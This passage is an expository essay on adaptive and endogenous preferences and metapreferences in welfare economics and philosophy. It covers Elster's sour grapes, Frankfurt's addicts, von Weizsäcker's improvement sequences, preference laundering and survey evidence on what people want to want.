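# Adaptive and endogenous preferences: judging welfare and learning values when wants are shaped by circumstance

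## What it means for a preference to be adaptive, endogenous or about another preference

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people have adjusted to what they can get. Endogenous preferences, a closely related idea, depend on the policy, product or situation being evaluated. Philosophers and economists study both because governments and their advisers commonly judge how well people's lives go by how far people get what they want. If the circumstances being judged have also shaped what people want, it is unclear how much getting it shows about their welfare. Engineers who build AI systems to infer human values from human choices have recently begun to face the same problem.

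Discussions of adaptive preferences usually start with a fable of Aesop's that La Fontaine put into verse. A fox, close to starving, sees red and apparently ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He wants to eat them but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for boors. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining. If somebody then fences off the vine for good, is the fox any worse off?

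A utilitarian who measures welfare by the satisfaction of wants has to say that a fox kept from grapes he thinks sour loses nothing. The political theorist Jon Elster (2016) found this hard to accept in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983. The fox thought the grapes sour only because he was convinced that he would never eat them, and it is awkward to justify excluding him by citing an opinion that his exclusion produced. Elster had pressed the same difficulty in a 1982 essay, *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, against every variety of utilitarianism, whether it judges acts or rules, and whether it adds welfare up or averages it.

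### How preferences enter a judgement about welfare

From here on, "preference" means a person's ranking of one option above another. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat it as a mental state that compares two alternatives and helps cause the choice between them. They write A ≻ B for "strictly prefers A to B". Decision theorists often also require transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and completeness (for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent).

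Many economists have treated statements about preferences as shorthand for statements about choices. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, gives the weak form of the rule for inferring preferences from choices: if a person could have had either x or y and took only x, then she does not prefer y to x. A preference inferred this way is a revealed preference. The rule does not apply to the fox, because grapes were never among his options and nothing he did reveals how he ranks them. We know his view only from his remark about the grapes, which makes it a stated preference.

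One view is that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Fumagalli (2025) defends a version of it in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. On this version, a preference is satisfied when the state of affairs the person prefers comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied. She is then better off than she would be in an otherwise identical situation where her preference went unmet.

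Such theories differ over which preferences count, and this affects whether the fence makes the fox worse off. If his actual preferences count, it doesn't. If only informed preferences count, meaning those he can form on accurate information and with some care, it probably does, since the grapes look ripe and his low opinion of them rests on a mistake. Ideal preferences, the ones he would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, give the same result.

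But a fox might know that the grapes are sweet and simply no longer want them, in which case he has no false belief to correct. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preference changes that come from learning something about the world from fundamental changes, which happen without such learning, and this fox's change is fundamental. Fumagalli says explicitly that the information and consistency conditions in his theory do not concern the psychological process that formed a preference, so a fox with true beliefs and a consistent ranking could meet them regardless of why he stopped wanting the grapes.

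An evaluator can also treat preferences as evidence of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people do not always consider their own interests, and even when they do, false beliefs may lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson still hold that when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. An economist can then use preferences as evidence without settling what welfare ultimately is.

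On this evidential reading, the question is whether the fox's judgment is reliable evidence about the grapes. He would have called them sour however they tasted, provided they hung high enough, so we can infer something about the height of the trellis from his judgment but very little about the fruit. The same is true of the second fox's loss of interest, which also depends on the height of the trellis. The evidential reading can therefore be used to identify a problem even when nobody holds a false belief, but the evaluator still needs another source of information about how grapes benefit foxes.

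The choice of reading has practical consequences. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard economic method for deciding whether a project is worth its price, commonly measures preferences by willingness to pay. The fox would pay nothing for a ladder, so the ladder fails the test. But if someone built it anyway and he tasted the grapes, he might value it highly.

### Three definitions, and how they come apart

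Economists call a preference endogenous when it depends on the policy, product or situation that someone is evaluating, as in the ladder example. They have traditionally assumed instead that tastes are given and stable, and that a policy changes only what people can have. Whether a preference is endogenous always depends on what is being evaluated, since a taste that depends on the ladder may not depend on the price of straw.

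An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to what is available. The literature uses the term in two senses. Elster applies it to any preference produced by this process of adjustment, however trivial. Researchers on poverty and development usually mean something more serious. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes their general concern as being with deprived people who adapt over time to objectively poor circumstances and then report more well-being than those circumstances warrant. Robeyns and Sen both belong to the capability approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be. Adaptation of this sort is among Sen's reasons for refusing to judge lives by happiness or fulfilled desire.

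Robeyns reports the philosopher Serene Khader's definition of the more serious kind of adaptive preference. Khader counts a preference as adaptive when it meets all three of these criteria: it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and we do not think the person would have formed it under better conditions. Unlike Elster's definition, Khader's needs some account of what flourishing is, if only a vague one.

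Elster's and Khader's definitions cover different cases. A well-fed fox who talks himself out of wanting grapes has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense but not in Khader's, because going without grapes does not threaten his flourishing. A woman who eats last and least in her household, as her mother did, and has never wished for more does not fit Elster's definition, because she has no frustrated desire to talk herself out of. If she is undernourished, Khader's definition may well fit. Some philosophers go further and hold that a preference loses standing when an unjust hierarchy has shaped it, which makes the source of the deprivation matter as well as its presence.

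A metapreference, or second-order preference, is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. It need not be adaptive or endogenous, and a preference can be adaptive or endogenous without involving a metapreference.

A student takes a course in wine tasting and comes to prefer dry wine to sweet. In a review of the course, her preference counts as endogenous, because the course produced it. It is not adaptive, because the shops sold both kinds before and after the course, and she was not fitting her wants to a limited supply. It is also not about another preference, since she has no opinion about what her tastes ought to be.

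A man who lives far inland has gradually lost interest in fresh fish because he could never buy it. His preference for other food is adaptive. If his town is evaluating a new bus timetable that doesn't affect the food supply, his preference is not endogenous to that evaluation. It would be endogenous if the town were considering a fish market.

Suppose someone who has always liked staying up late wishes that she preferred early nights. Her wish is a metapreference, and it is not adaptive, because both options are open to her and she formed it by thinking about how she feels in the mornings. If her library is reviewing its weekend hours, the wish is not endogenous either, because it does not depend on those hours. A preference can still have more than one of these properties. For example, a metapreference is adaptive if a person gives up wishing she were more ambitious because ambition has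 never helped anyone she knows.

### Adaptation behind one's back, and character planning

Unlike the fox, some people deliberately fit their wants to their circumstances. A runner with a ruined knee may decide to take up swimming and teach herself to enjoy it. Elster calls this character planning and does not count it as a fault. Stoic and Buddhist advice about desire is similar. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. For Kolm, the illusion to expose is that of desire itself.

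On Elster's account, the fox's wants change without his choosing it. Wanting something he cannot have is painful, and this tension, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, sets off a process that removes the want without his noticing. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) collects Elster's descriptions of how adaptation differs from character planning. Adaptation takes place "behind the back" of the agent, while character planning is a conscious strategy. Adaptation usually works by downgrading the options out of reach, and planning by upgrading the ones within it. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, as when the fox goes past indifference to contempt, whereas a careful planner can bring her wants exactly into line with her possibilities.

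Colburn treats downgrading and overshooting as typical signs of adaptation, but not as what distinguishes it from character planning. He finds three candidates for that distinction in Elster's text, and they do not pick out the same cases. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning presumably has causes too. Elster also says that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger or sleepiness, and nobody thinks that makes the desire to eat suspect.

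Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while metapreferences shape planned ones. The runner wants to want to swim, but the fox has no comparable wish about his appetite for grapes. Colburn, who discusses this proposal at greatest length, doesn't think it matches the distinction between conscious and unconscious change. In his example, a perpetually hungry person deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food to get as much of it as possible. She adjusts her preferences knowingly, but hunger drives her to do so.

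Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the agent is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. This is plausible for the fox, who could not say to himself "I think they are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour. The runner, by contrast, can give the whole history of her love of swimming and still love it. This suggests that an evaluator might check whether the person could know why she has the preference and still have it, although an interview may not be a good way to find out, because the influence is hidden from the person who would have to report it.

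### Where the idea of a metapreference comes from

Elster could appeal to metapreferences because philosophers and economists had introduced the notion about a decade earlier. The best-known source is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), whose central figure is an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and when he takes it he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him.

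Frankfurt distinguishes two senses of "wanting to want". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves him to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, while a second-order volition is the narrower desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but not want it to move him to take the drug. Anyone who surveys people about what they want to want will meet this ambiguity, because the phrase can mean either.

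Frankfurt compared the unwilling addict with two others. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and wants to keep it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls the wanton, may have conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. All three take the drug, so someone who only watched them take it could not tell them apart.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, carried the idea into that field in 1974 with a paper called "Preference among Preferences". His device was to treat the statement that someone prefers A to B as a proposition like any other, which can then be one of the things that she ranks. Write S for smoking and N for not smoking. The reluctant smoker's state is

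S ≻ N, together with (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to be a person with the opposite preference. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first compares ways of spending the next ten minutes and the second compares states of her own mind. The second is a metapreference, a preference about preferences, and the notation also allows preferences about metapreferences.

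The economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking preference rankings for a different reason. He thought economists expected too much of a single ranking. He set out the idea in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), and in *Rational Fools* (1977) he argued that simple preference rankings have to give way to a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. Economists, he complained, give a person one ordering and use it to represent his interests, his welfare, his view of what should be done and his actual behaviour. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?", and thought that someone with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

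Sen applied the idea of ranking preference orderings to the prisoners' dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. If each acted as if he preferred to keep silent, both would do better even by their actual preferences. A prisoner who sees this has a reason to rank that other ordering above his own. His reason concerns the common good, whereas Frankfurt's addict may be thinking only of himself.

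Silva-Leander has tried to formalise this part of Sen's work. He gives each person two rankings of the same options, one self-centred and one reasoned, and defines the reasoned ranking as one on which the members of a group converge. If a person takes x and leaves y, an observer can conclude that at least one of her rankings favours x, but cannot tell which. Her choice therefore doesn't reveal what serves her own utility, whereas in the simpler theory it would. The formalisation is narrower than Sen's idea because it ranks options twice, while Sen and Jeffrey rank the rankings themselves. It also assumes that nobody takes x and leaves y while either ranking strictly favours y, so it can't describe a smoker who smokes even though her reasoned ranking puts not smoking first.

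### The decisions an evaluator faces

Suppose an education ministry is considering a secondary school for girls in a district that has never had one. Most of the girls say they would rather start work. The ministry wants to know how far their answers show what is good for them.

The ministry first has to find out whether the preference depends on the school's absence. If girls in similar districts with schools say much the same, adaptation is a less likely explanation, and the ministry has more reason to take the answer at face value. If opening the school would change that answer, the ministry has two rankings, one from before and one from after, and no obvious reason to judge by either alone.

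The ministry can then ask the girls what they would like to want. Some may say they wish they cared more about study, and others that they are content as they are. The ministry has to decide whether these answers have any authority over the preferences they concern, since the answers also have a history and may have been shaped by the same circumstances.

The next question is whether the unequal standing of girls and boys in the district has shaped the preference, or the wish, and whether that would discredit it. The ministry can then decide whether to discount the preference, giving it less weight or none in judging the girls' welfare. Even if it does, compelling a girl to attend school for her own good is a separate decision. That is paternalism, and it needs a justification beyond the finding that her preference is poor evidence of her welfare.

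## Comparing welfare when the policy changes the preferences that judge it

The education ministry first had to find out whether the girls lacked interest in school because they had no school. Cities face a similar task when they restrict cars. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan to take cars out of its centre, and many residents objected. Once the cars had gone, approval was high. The policy may have changed what people prefer, but their change of mind could also have other explanations.

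### Telling a new taste from new beliefs, prices and habits

Residents may have feared that shops would close, and then seen them stay open. If so, they always preferred a lively centre without cars to a lively centre with them, and only their beliefs about the policy's effects changed. Or parking may have become more expensive and buses more frequent, so that people with the same tastes are now better off leaving the car at home. Practice can also make cycling easier, since someone who has cycled to work for a year is fitter and knows which streets to avoid. In all these cases the evaluator can keep using a single standard of welfare. She needs a second one only if people with the same beliefs and skills, facing the same prices and services, would now rank the options differently.

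In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that their fellow economists should never explain behaviour by differences or changes in tastes. Their hypothesis, as summarised in von Weizsäcker (2013), *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, was that everyone has the same fixed preferences. Saying that a woman buys chocolate ice cream because she prefers it to vanilla adds nothing to the observation that she buys it. Stigler and Becker compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains because both will still be there tomorrow and are "the same to all men", a line quoted in Bowles (2023), *Herbert Gintis and the societal origins of preferences*. They explained habit by treating experience as a kind of capital. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at enjoying it and so listens more, but her underlying taste for enjoyment doesn't change.

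This is a useful discipline, because it makes the evaluator look for beliefs and prices first. It has trouble with people who favour whatever is already in place. Suppose a household is considering an efficient boiler that has an even chance of saving it €1,200 or costing it €800, compared with an ordinary one. Many people give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, measuring both from what they are used to. To such a household the boiler is worth

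½ × 1,200 − ½ × 2 × 800 = −200.

Now a law makes efficient boilers the only kind on sale, and the household comes to regard the gamble as normal. It stops giving the possible loss extra weight, and the value becomes

½ × 1,200 − ½ × 800 = +200.

The household has learned nothing about boilers, and the stakes are the same. If the government repeals the law, the value drops back to −200. Learning doesn't reverse like this, because people keep their knowledge after a repeal.

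Stigler and Becker could answer that the household has always had one fixed taste, a dislike of losses measured from whatever is normal. That may be right as psychology, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether to pass the law, because the household's view of the boiler still depends on whether she passes it.

Real cases are rarely this simple, and no city will reopen its centre to traffic just to test whether opinion reverses. An evaluator can still ask people to compare the options at equal cost, giving special attention to those who have tried both. If opinion shifts as soon as the policy does, before people have had time to learn much, she has some reason to suspect that the preferences themselves have changed.

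### Two cities and two standards

Suppose a council can build a city around either cars or bicycles, and its choice will shape the residents' tastes. The scores below are invented.

| | Car life | Cycling life |
|---|---|---|
| People formed in a car city | 6 | 4 |
| People formed in a cycling city | 3 | 7 |

Each group favours its own city, so an evaluator who follows local opinion will recommend keeping both cities as they are. But if traffic became so bad that car-city people rated car life 3 and cyclists rated it 2, both groups would prefer the cycling city. The council could then build that city without deciding whose preferences to use.

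In the original scores, cyclists in a cycling city reach 7, while drivers in a car city reach only 6. This favours the cycling city only if a point means the same for both groups. Scores of this kind represent how a person ranks options and gambles over them, and they represent it equally well if we double or halve them all. If we halve the cyclists' scores, they become 1.5 and 3.5. The cyclists would still make the same choices, but the drivers' 6 is now well above the cyclists' 3.5.

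Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, proposes a way to set the scale. The possible life a person considers best scores 1, and the one she considers worst scores 0. Any other life scores p if she would be indifferent between living it and a lottery with probability p of the best life and 1 − p of the worst. If we read the table as tenths on this scale, a cyclist would be indifferent between her present life and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best life she can conceive of and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. We can compare 0.7 with 0.6 only if we assume that 0 and 1 represent the same levels of welfare for everyone being compared. The scores also depend on which lives are counted as possible. If the two in the table were the only ones, each group would score 1 in its own city and the cycling city's lead would disappear.

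Even with a common scale, the council has to decide whose scores to use. Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which compare situations while a person's tastes and values stay the same, from extended preferences, which compare combinations of a situation and a set of tastes and values. A change in limited preferences alone need not cause difficulty. He describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then comes to prefer steak. Because she has only ever cared about pleasure, she can use that same standard to compare eating fish when she prefers fish with eating steak when she prefers steak. Stigler and Becker in effect treated everyone as having an unchanging standard, as she does.

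Voorhoeve's other example is Paul, a struggling artist who cares about art and wants to go on caring about it. By his present extended preferences, his life scores 0.8, and life as a successful banker with a banker's values scores 0.3. If he became that banker, he would give his new life a score of 1. If we judge each life by the preferences that go with it, his score rises from 0.8 to 1, and we have to call the change an improvement even though Paul the artist objects to it. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, his score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and we would still call the banker badly off in a life he thinks ideal. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced or deceived Paul, so we cannot dismiss the artist's preferences or the banker's on that ground.

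Averaging Paul's preferences over time does not help much. Suppose he was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, and we weight each set of preferences by how long he holds it. Evening classes to restore his love of art could then count as good for him even though he now sees no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that no measure of preference satisfaction can respect all of a person's judgements about her own good. He suggests using a public list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours, together with whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. With such a list, we do not have to choose between the artist's preferences and the banker's, but somebody still has to weigh the items when they conflict.

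### Judging a city by the people it forms

Economists had begun to face this problem decades earlier. In *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development*, Gintis (1972) argued that welfare depends on what a person is as well as on what she has. He thought economic institutions affect both. According to Bowles, his collaborator for half a century, Gintis was more interested in the effects of ordinary prices and jobs than in deliberate persuasion by teachers and advertisers. People don't develop a taste for classical music if they can never afford a concert. A brutalising job is unpleasant and also harms the development of the person who does it.

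Gintis therefore wanted to judge institutions partly by the preferences they develop. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel quote his comparison of a steel plant with Alcoholics Anonymous. Both achieve what people could not achieve alone, but economists who take wants as given count what the steel plant does as welfare and have no way to count a change in a drinker's wants. Gintis imagined a society with the opposite bias, whose analysts study spiritual growth in detail and leave material needs to informal groups. These analysts would rate highly economies that we consider very inefficient.

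The council therefore has to ask what sort of people each city will produce, and it needs a standard for judging the answer. Albert and Hahnel would judge institutions by how well they foster self-management, solidarity and variety. A resident who would rather have a quick drive to work than more solidarity can fairly ask why that list should count for more than her preference. Gintis himself wrote that the social sciences of his day could not hope to know how alternative institutions would affect individual development.

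### Improvement one step at a time

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker wanted to avoid any such list. He compares endogenous preferences to a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it measures. He thinks such a rod might still be useful if we knew how its length changes. His proposed law is that preferences are adaptive in a technical sense: if someone used to x prefers y to x, she will still prefer y to x once she is used to y. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also satisfy this law, and it doesn't refer to deprivation, so it covers far more than the adaptive preferences discussed in the development literature.

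The law makes consent more informative than refusal. If people in the car city want the cycling city, their new tastes won't make them regret the change. If they don't want it, we learn less, because they might approve of it after a few years.

Von Weizsäcker next considers a gradual change, through a mixed city halfway between the two. People in the car city rank the mixed city first, their own second and the cycling city last. After some years in the mixed city, they rank the cycling city first and the car city last. Once used to the cycling city, they want to stay. The council can therefore move from cars to bicycles in two steps, each of which residents welcome at the time, and no such route leads back. Von Weizsäcker calls this an improvement sequence and counts its end as better than its beginning. The method compares options by one set of preferences at a time, so it does not need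 to compare a 6 with a 7.

It would fail if such a sequence could lead back to its starting point, and von Weizsäcker shows that adaptive preferences do not rule this out. Take three options and write the ranking of people used to each:

- used to A: B ≻ A ≻ C
- used to B: C ≻ B ≻ A
- used to C: A ≻ C ≻ B

These preferences obey his law, yet people would willingly move from A to B, then to C, then back to A, and nothing would have improved.

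He adds conditions under which adaptive preferences never produce such cycles. The options must be bundles of goods in continuously varying amounts, and more of every good must be better. Preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in a bundle or in a person's tastes do not reverse a strict ranking. He also needs a regularity condition, which concerns indifference curves. An indifference curve joins bundles that a person with given preferences finds equally good. With two goods, the curves of two different sets of preferences through the same bundle must either coincide or meet only at that bundle. With more goods, he also assumes that if a sequence goes from x to z by way of y, some mixture of x and z could replace y as the intermediate step.

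He also proves a converse, that a single fixed index ranks all the bundles if there are no cycles and people's long-run demand at given prices does not depend on the tastes they started with. The index ranks one bundle above another exactly when an improvement sequence leads from the second to the first. Economists could use this index much as they once used fixed preferences.

The theorems are powerful if their conditions hold, but the council may have trouble meeting them. A city is not a bundle of goods in adjustable amounts, and building half a tram bridge doesn't bring it halfway to a tram network. Albert and Hahnel report that the economists Ahmad El-Safty and Robert Pollak found an earlier, 1971 version of the approach workable only in "a narrow class of cases". The later theorems state sufficient conditions more carefully, but a user still has to check whether they hold.

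Von Weizsäcker justifies counting the steps by assuming that people would choose a path of improvements over staying put, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way. He calls this a weak assumption, and for rising incomes it probably is. But Paul would reject it if the path led through a series of attractive promotions to a banker's life and values. So might someone who sees that she could be led from small bets to heavy gambling by steps that each look good to her at the time. Paul's objection is a metapreference, and von Weizsäcker declines to consult metapreferences because, he argues, doing so brings fixed preferences back one level up.

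Von Weizsäcker also welcomes a looser test, which a change passes if people later agree that it was an improvement. In a market economy, he says, entrepreneurs can introduce products that most people would have voted against, and people may then come to agree that the change was an improvement. Replacing the car city with the cycling city passes this test, and so does the reverse. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker adds that adaptive preferences are a prerequisite for stable and legitimate institutions. But people can get used to bad institutions as well as good ones, so an evaluator cannot judge from stability alone whether an institution is good.

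### Outlooks that people choose, and taxes that change tastes

So far the residents have been passive. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who adopt a worldview, and with it a way of judging their experiences. When a person considers a new worldview, she evaluates the life that goes with it partly from the new point of view and partly from her present one. If λ is the weight on her present view, the new life is worth

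(1 − λ) × its score under the new view + λ × its score under the present view.

A low λ makes her more flexible. Suppose a driver from the car city is considering becoming a committed cyclist and treats the scores in the table as comparable. The cycling life is worth 7(1 − λ) + 4λ = 7 − 3λ to her, and her current life is worth 6, so she will change if λ is below one third. A cyclist considering the opposite change would get 6 − 3λ, which is always less than the 7 she has now, so she will remain a cyclist.

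Bernheim and colleagues prove in their online appendix that this holds more generally. A person who wrongly expects to keep each new worldview permanently will still not cycle among the unmixed worldviews. Suppose each way of life is scored under the worldview that favours it most. Every switch she makes takes her to a life with a higher score, so she can never return to an earlier one. Von Weizsäcker uses nearly the same argument in a simplified proof of his own theorem, where he assumes that each bundle gives the most utility to the person who is used to it.

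Both arguments need scores that are comparable across outlooks. If we halve the cyclists' scores again, the driver never changes, and the cyclist takes up driving if her λ is below five ninths. This sensitivity to scale is harmless within the model because the person compares the scores herself, but a council has no access to her comparison. The council also can't infer the right weight from the fact that she has one. With λ = 1 it would judge by present preferences alone, with λ = 0 by future ones alone, and any value in between is a version of the compromise that Voorhoeve rejects.

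In *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues study climate policies that change consumers' tastes. In their model, a consumer divides her spending between a clean good and a dirty one, and α is the weight of the clean good in her utility. A carbon tax raises the price of the dirty good, but it may also change α. If the tax makes people feel that they have paid for the right to pollute, α falls and the government needs a higher tax to reach the same target. If the tax strengthens their concern for the climate, α rises and a lower tax is enough.

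Predicting that much requires no view about which α is best. Mattauch and colleagues also conclude that planners can undervalue low-carbon infrastructure if they ignore its effect on how people like to travel. Part of this is prediction too, since a cycle path replaces more car journeys if people come to enjoy cycling. But valuing the benefit to the cyclists themselves requires choosing which of their tastes to use, those from before the change or those from after it. Suppose a tram line costs €50 million, and residents would pay €40 million for it before it opens and €70 million after ten years of using it. If the difference is due to a change in taste, calling the first figure too low assumes that the later taste is the right one to use.

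Mattauch and colleagues consider two ways to compare consumers with different values of α. One is to find a common unit, such as the satisfaction of a better self-image, which shifts the measure of welfare away from preferences towards experience. The other is to suppose that the consumer would like to be the sort of person who cares about the climate. A survey could ask people whether they would like to be that sort of person, or which option they would want themselves to choose, but they already live under some policy, which may have shaped their answers.

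### Looking for the true preference

Behavioural economists face a smaller version of the same problem. In an experiment described by Beck (2022) in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar, which they would receive at noon a week later. Their choices depended on whether they were asked early or late in the afternoon. The time of asking makes no difference to the snack, so many economists would call one of the answers a mistake and try to correct it. Such correction is called preference laundering, or purification in Beck's terms.

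To write it down, let U(x, f) be the utility that represents a person's choices about option x in context f. Let V(x) be her true utility, the same in every context. The difference is her bias:

b(x, f) = U(x, f) − V(x).

If we know the bias, we can subtract it from U to recover V. But we observe only choices, from which we can infer at best U. Suppose a worker's choices put the apple one point ahead early in the afternoon and the chocolate two points ahead later. She may truly prefer the apple by one point and be biased towards chocolate by three in the late afternoon, or she may truly prefer the chocolate by two and be biased towards the apple by three in the early afternoon. Both accounts fit her choices perfectly, so the economist needs a theory of which influences are distortions to decide between them. One method Beck describes fits a model of how people actually choose under risk,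 then derives the preferences they would have if they followed standard expected utility theory. It gives a definite answer because it takes that theory as the standard of correct choice.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that preference laundering assumes an "inner rational agent". On their reading, economists who launder preferences picture a person as a rational chooser inside a psychological shell. The chooser has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and laundering removes the distortion. But no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such a chooser. If the worker has no inner chooser with a settled preference between apples and chocolate, there is no V for the economist to recover.

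Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what someone would prefer if she were rational without assuming an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each binge immediately afterwards. He concluded that she would surely choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. Infante and his co-authors answered that the example makes sense only if we assume the inner agent.

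Beck thinks the two sides have different ideas of rationality. On a procedural view, a preference is rational if a sound process of reasoning produced it, so a laundered preference does seem to need an inner reasoner to produce it. On a structural view, rationality depends on how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. A person's laundered preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes were structurally rational. The woman's preference for cake conflicts with her regret, her knowledge and her concern for her health, which all fit with a preference for fruit. This seems to me a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, because it doesn't require an inner reasoner.

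Laundering preferences, or correcting them in light of a person's other attitudes, works as long as the policy leaves those other attitudes unchanged. A cafeteria manager who moves the cake to the back of the counter does not change anyone's wish to be healthy, so that wish can help to decide between cake and fruit. But a council that rebuilds a city may change how much people like being outdoors, how they feel about a slow journey and what they think a street is for. Because drivers and cyclists each have attitudes that fit well with how they travel, laundering each group's preferences is likely to leave us with the same two rankings.

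### Letting preferences fix a range

A more recent proposal for evaluating large policies does without one true ranking. It builds on a framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which separates options from the conditions in which people choose among them. The evaluator first discards preferences that rest on false beliefs, such as a fear that all the shops will close. If the remaining preferences still vary with the conditions, she treats them as the limits of a range. Like Hausman and McPherson, she takes preferences as evidence of welfare, so she can use other evidence to choose a point within the range.

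Suppose well-informed people used to the car city would pay €200 a year to avoid the change, while people used to the cycling city value it at €400 a year. The value of the change to a resident then lies between −€200 and +€400. If the council could add a benefit that everyone values at €300, the whole range would be above zero and the council could go ahead. Without that benefit, we can't tell from preferences whether the change is good or bad. The same problem arises in the boiler example, where the range is −€200 to +€200.

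The council can then look at studies of health, noise or access to work. If these suggest a benefit worth €250 a year, it may use that figure. If they suggest €600, it may not go above €400, because no informed resident in either city values the change at more than that. This limit is a matter of political legitimacy. Even with very good evidence for €600, a government should not impose a standard of welfare that the people concerned would not accept under any of the conditions considered.

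This avoids choosing between drivers and cyclists, but the range is easier to accept in some cases than in others. A worker who wants an apple at one o'clock and chocolate at four may well have no settled preference, and a range describes her fairly. But people in the two cities do have settled preferences, the drivers for driving and the cyclists for cycling, and an evaluator who combines these into one vague preference does so because it is useful to her. She also has to forecast one end of the range, since nobody has yet lived in the city the council is thinking of building.

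The width of the range depends on which conditions she admits. Excluding preferences based on false beliefs doesn't fully settle this. A third city might make its residents love ten-hour commutes without telling them anything false, and she would still have to decide whether their enthusiasm should extend the range. *The view from manywhere* (2023) values a variety of viewpoints, and ranks a situation higher when people are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face a choice. That criterion gives the council a reason to let residents try both kinds of street before it builds, though they may still disagree afterwards.

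When the range includes both gains and losses, the council has to rely on outside evidence to judge the policy, and that evidence has its own problems. People's answers to life-satisfaction surveys may adapt to their city just as their preferences do. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found, in a laboratory experiment and in surveys about important economic decisions, that happiness and satisfaction are not sufficient to measure welfare, although methods based on choices also mismeasure it. Health records are less affected by adaptation. But if people would live longer in the cycling city and see more of their families in the car city, the council still has to decide how much each is worth, and the residents of the two cities may weigh them differently.

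## Finding out what people want to want

A resident of the car city may drive to work every day and still wish that she enjoyed cycling. An evaluator could consider this wish as well as the tastes of drivers and cyclists. But, as with Frankfurt's addicts, nobody could learn of the wish just by watching her drive. The evaluator would have to ask her or find a choice she would make differently if she had the wish.

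### Asking

In Great Britain, 52.7 per cent of smokers aged 16 and over say they want to quit, according to official figures that Ferreira cites in *Which choices merit deference?* Some of them presumably resemble the unwilling addict and would like to lose the craving. Others may enjoy smoking and object only to the cough and the price. They would carry on if cigarettes became free and harmless, so their wish to quit isn't a metapreference. A surveyor could ask smokers whether they would still want to lose their desire to smoke if cigarettes were free and harmless, but few of them will have thought about it.

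Asking about a particular choice is easier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options to people. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and left time for about seven and a half hours' sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only six. The researchers asked which job people thought they would choose, and then "which would you want yourself to choose?" The second answer is a stated meta-choice.

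They put both questions to 929 people: 497 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, who considered six such pairs, and 432 Cornell students, who considered ten. In 28 per cent of cases, the option people expected to choose was not the one they wanted themselves to choose. Ferreira gives the number of cases as 7,302, which is the total if nobody had skipped a question (497 × 6 + 432 × 10). Some of the patients did skip questions, mostly because the doctor called them in, so the true number must be lower.

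The 28 per cent is a share of answers, not of people, and it compares what respondents expected to choose with what they wanted themselves to choose. A student who underestimates her willpower will therefore appear to be in conflict even if she would in fact choose what she wants herself to choose. Some of the disagreement may also come from asking the two questions together, which invites people to look for a contrast. Benjamin and colleagues could check for this in another part of their survey, where they compared expected choices with predictions about happiness. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people answered each.

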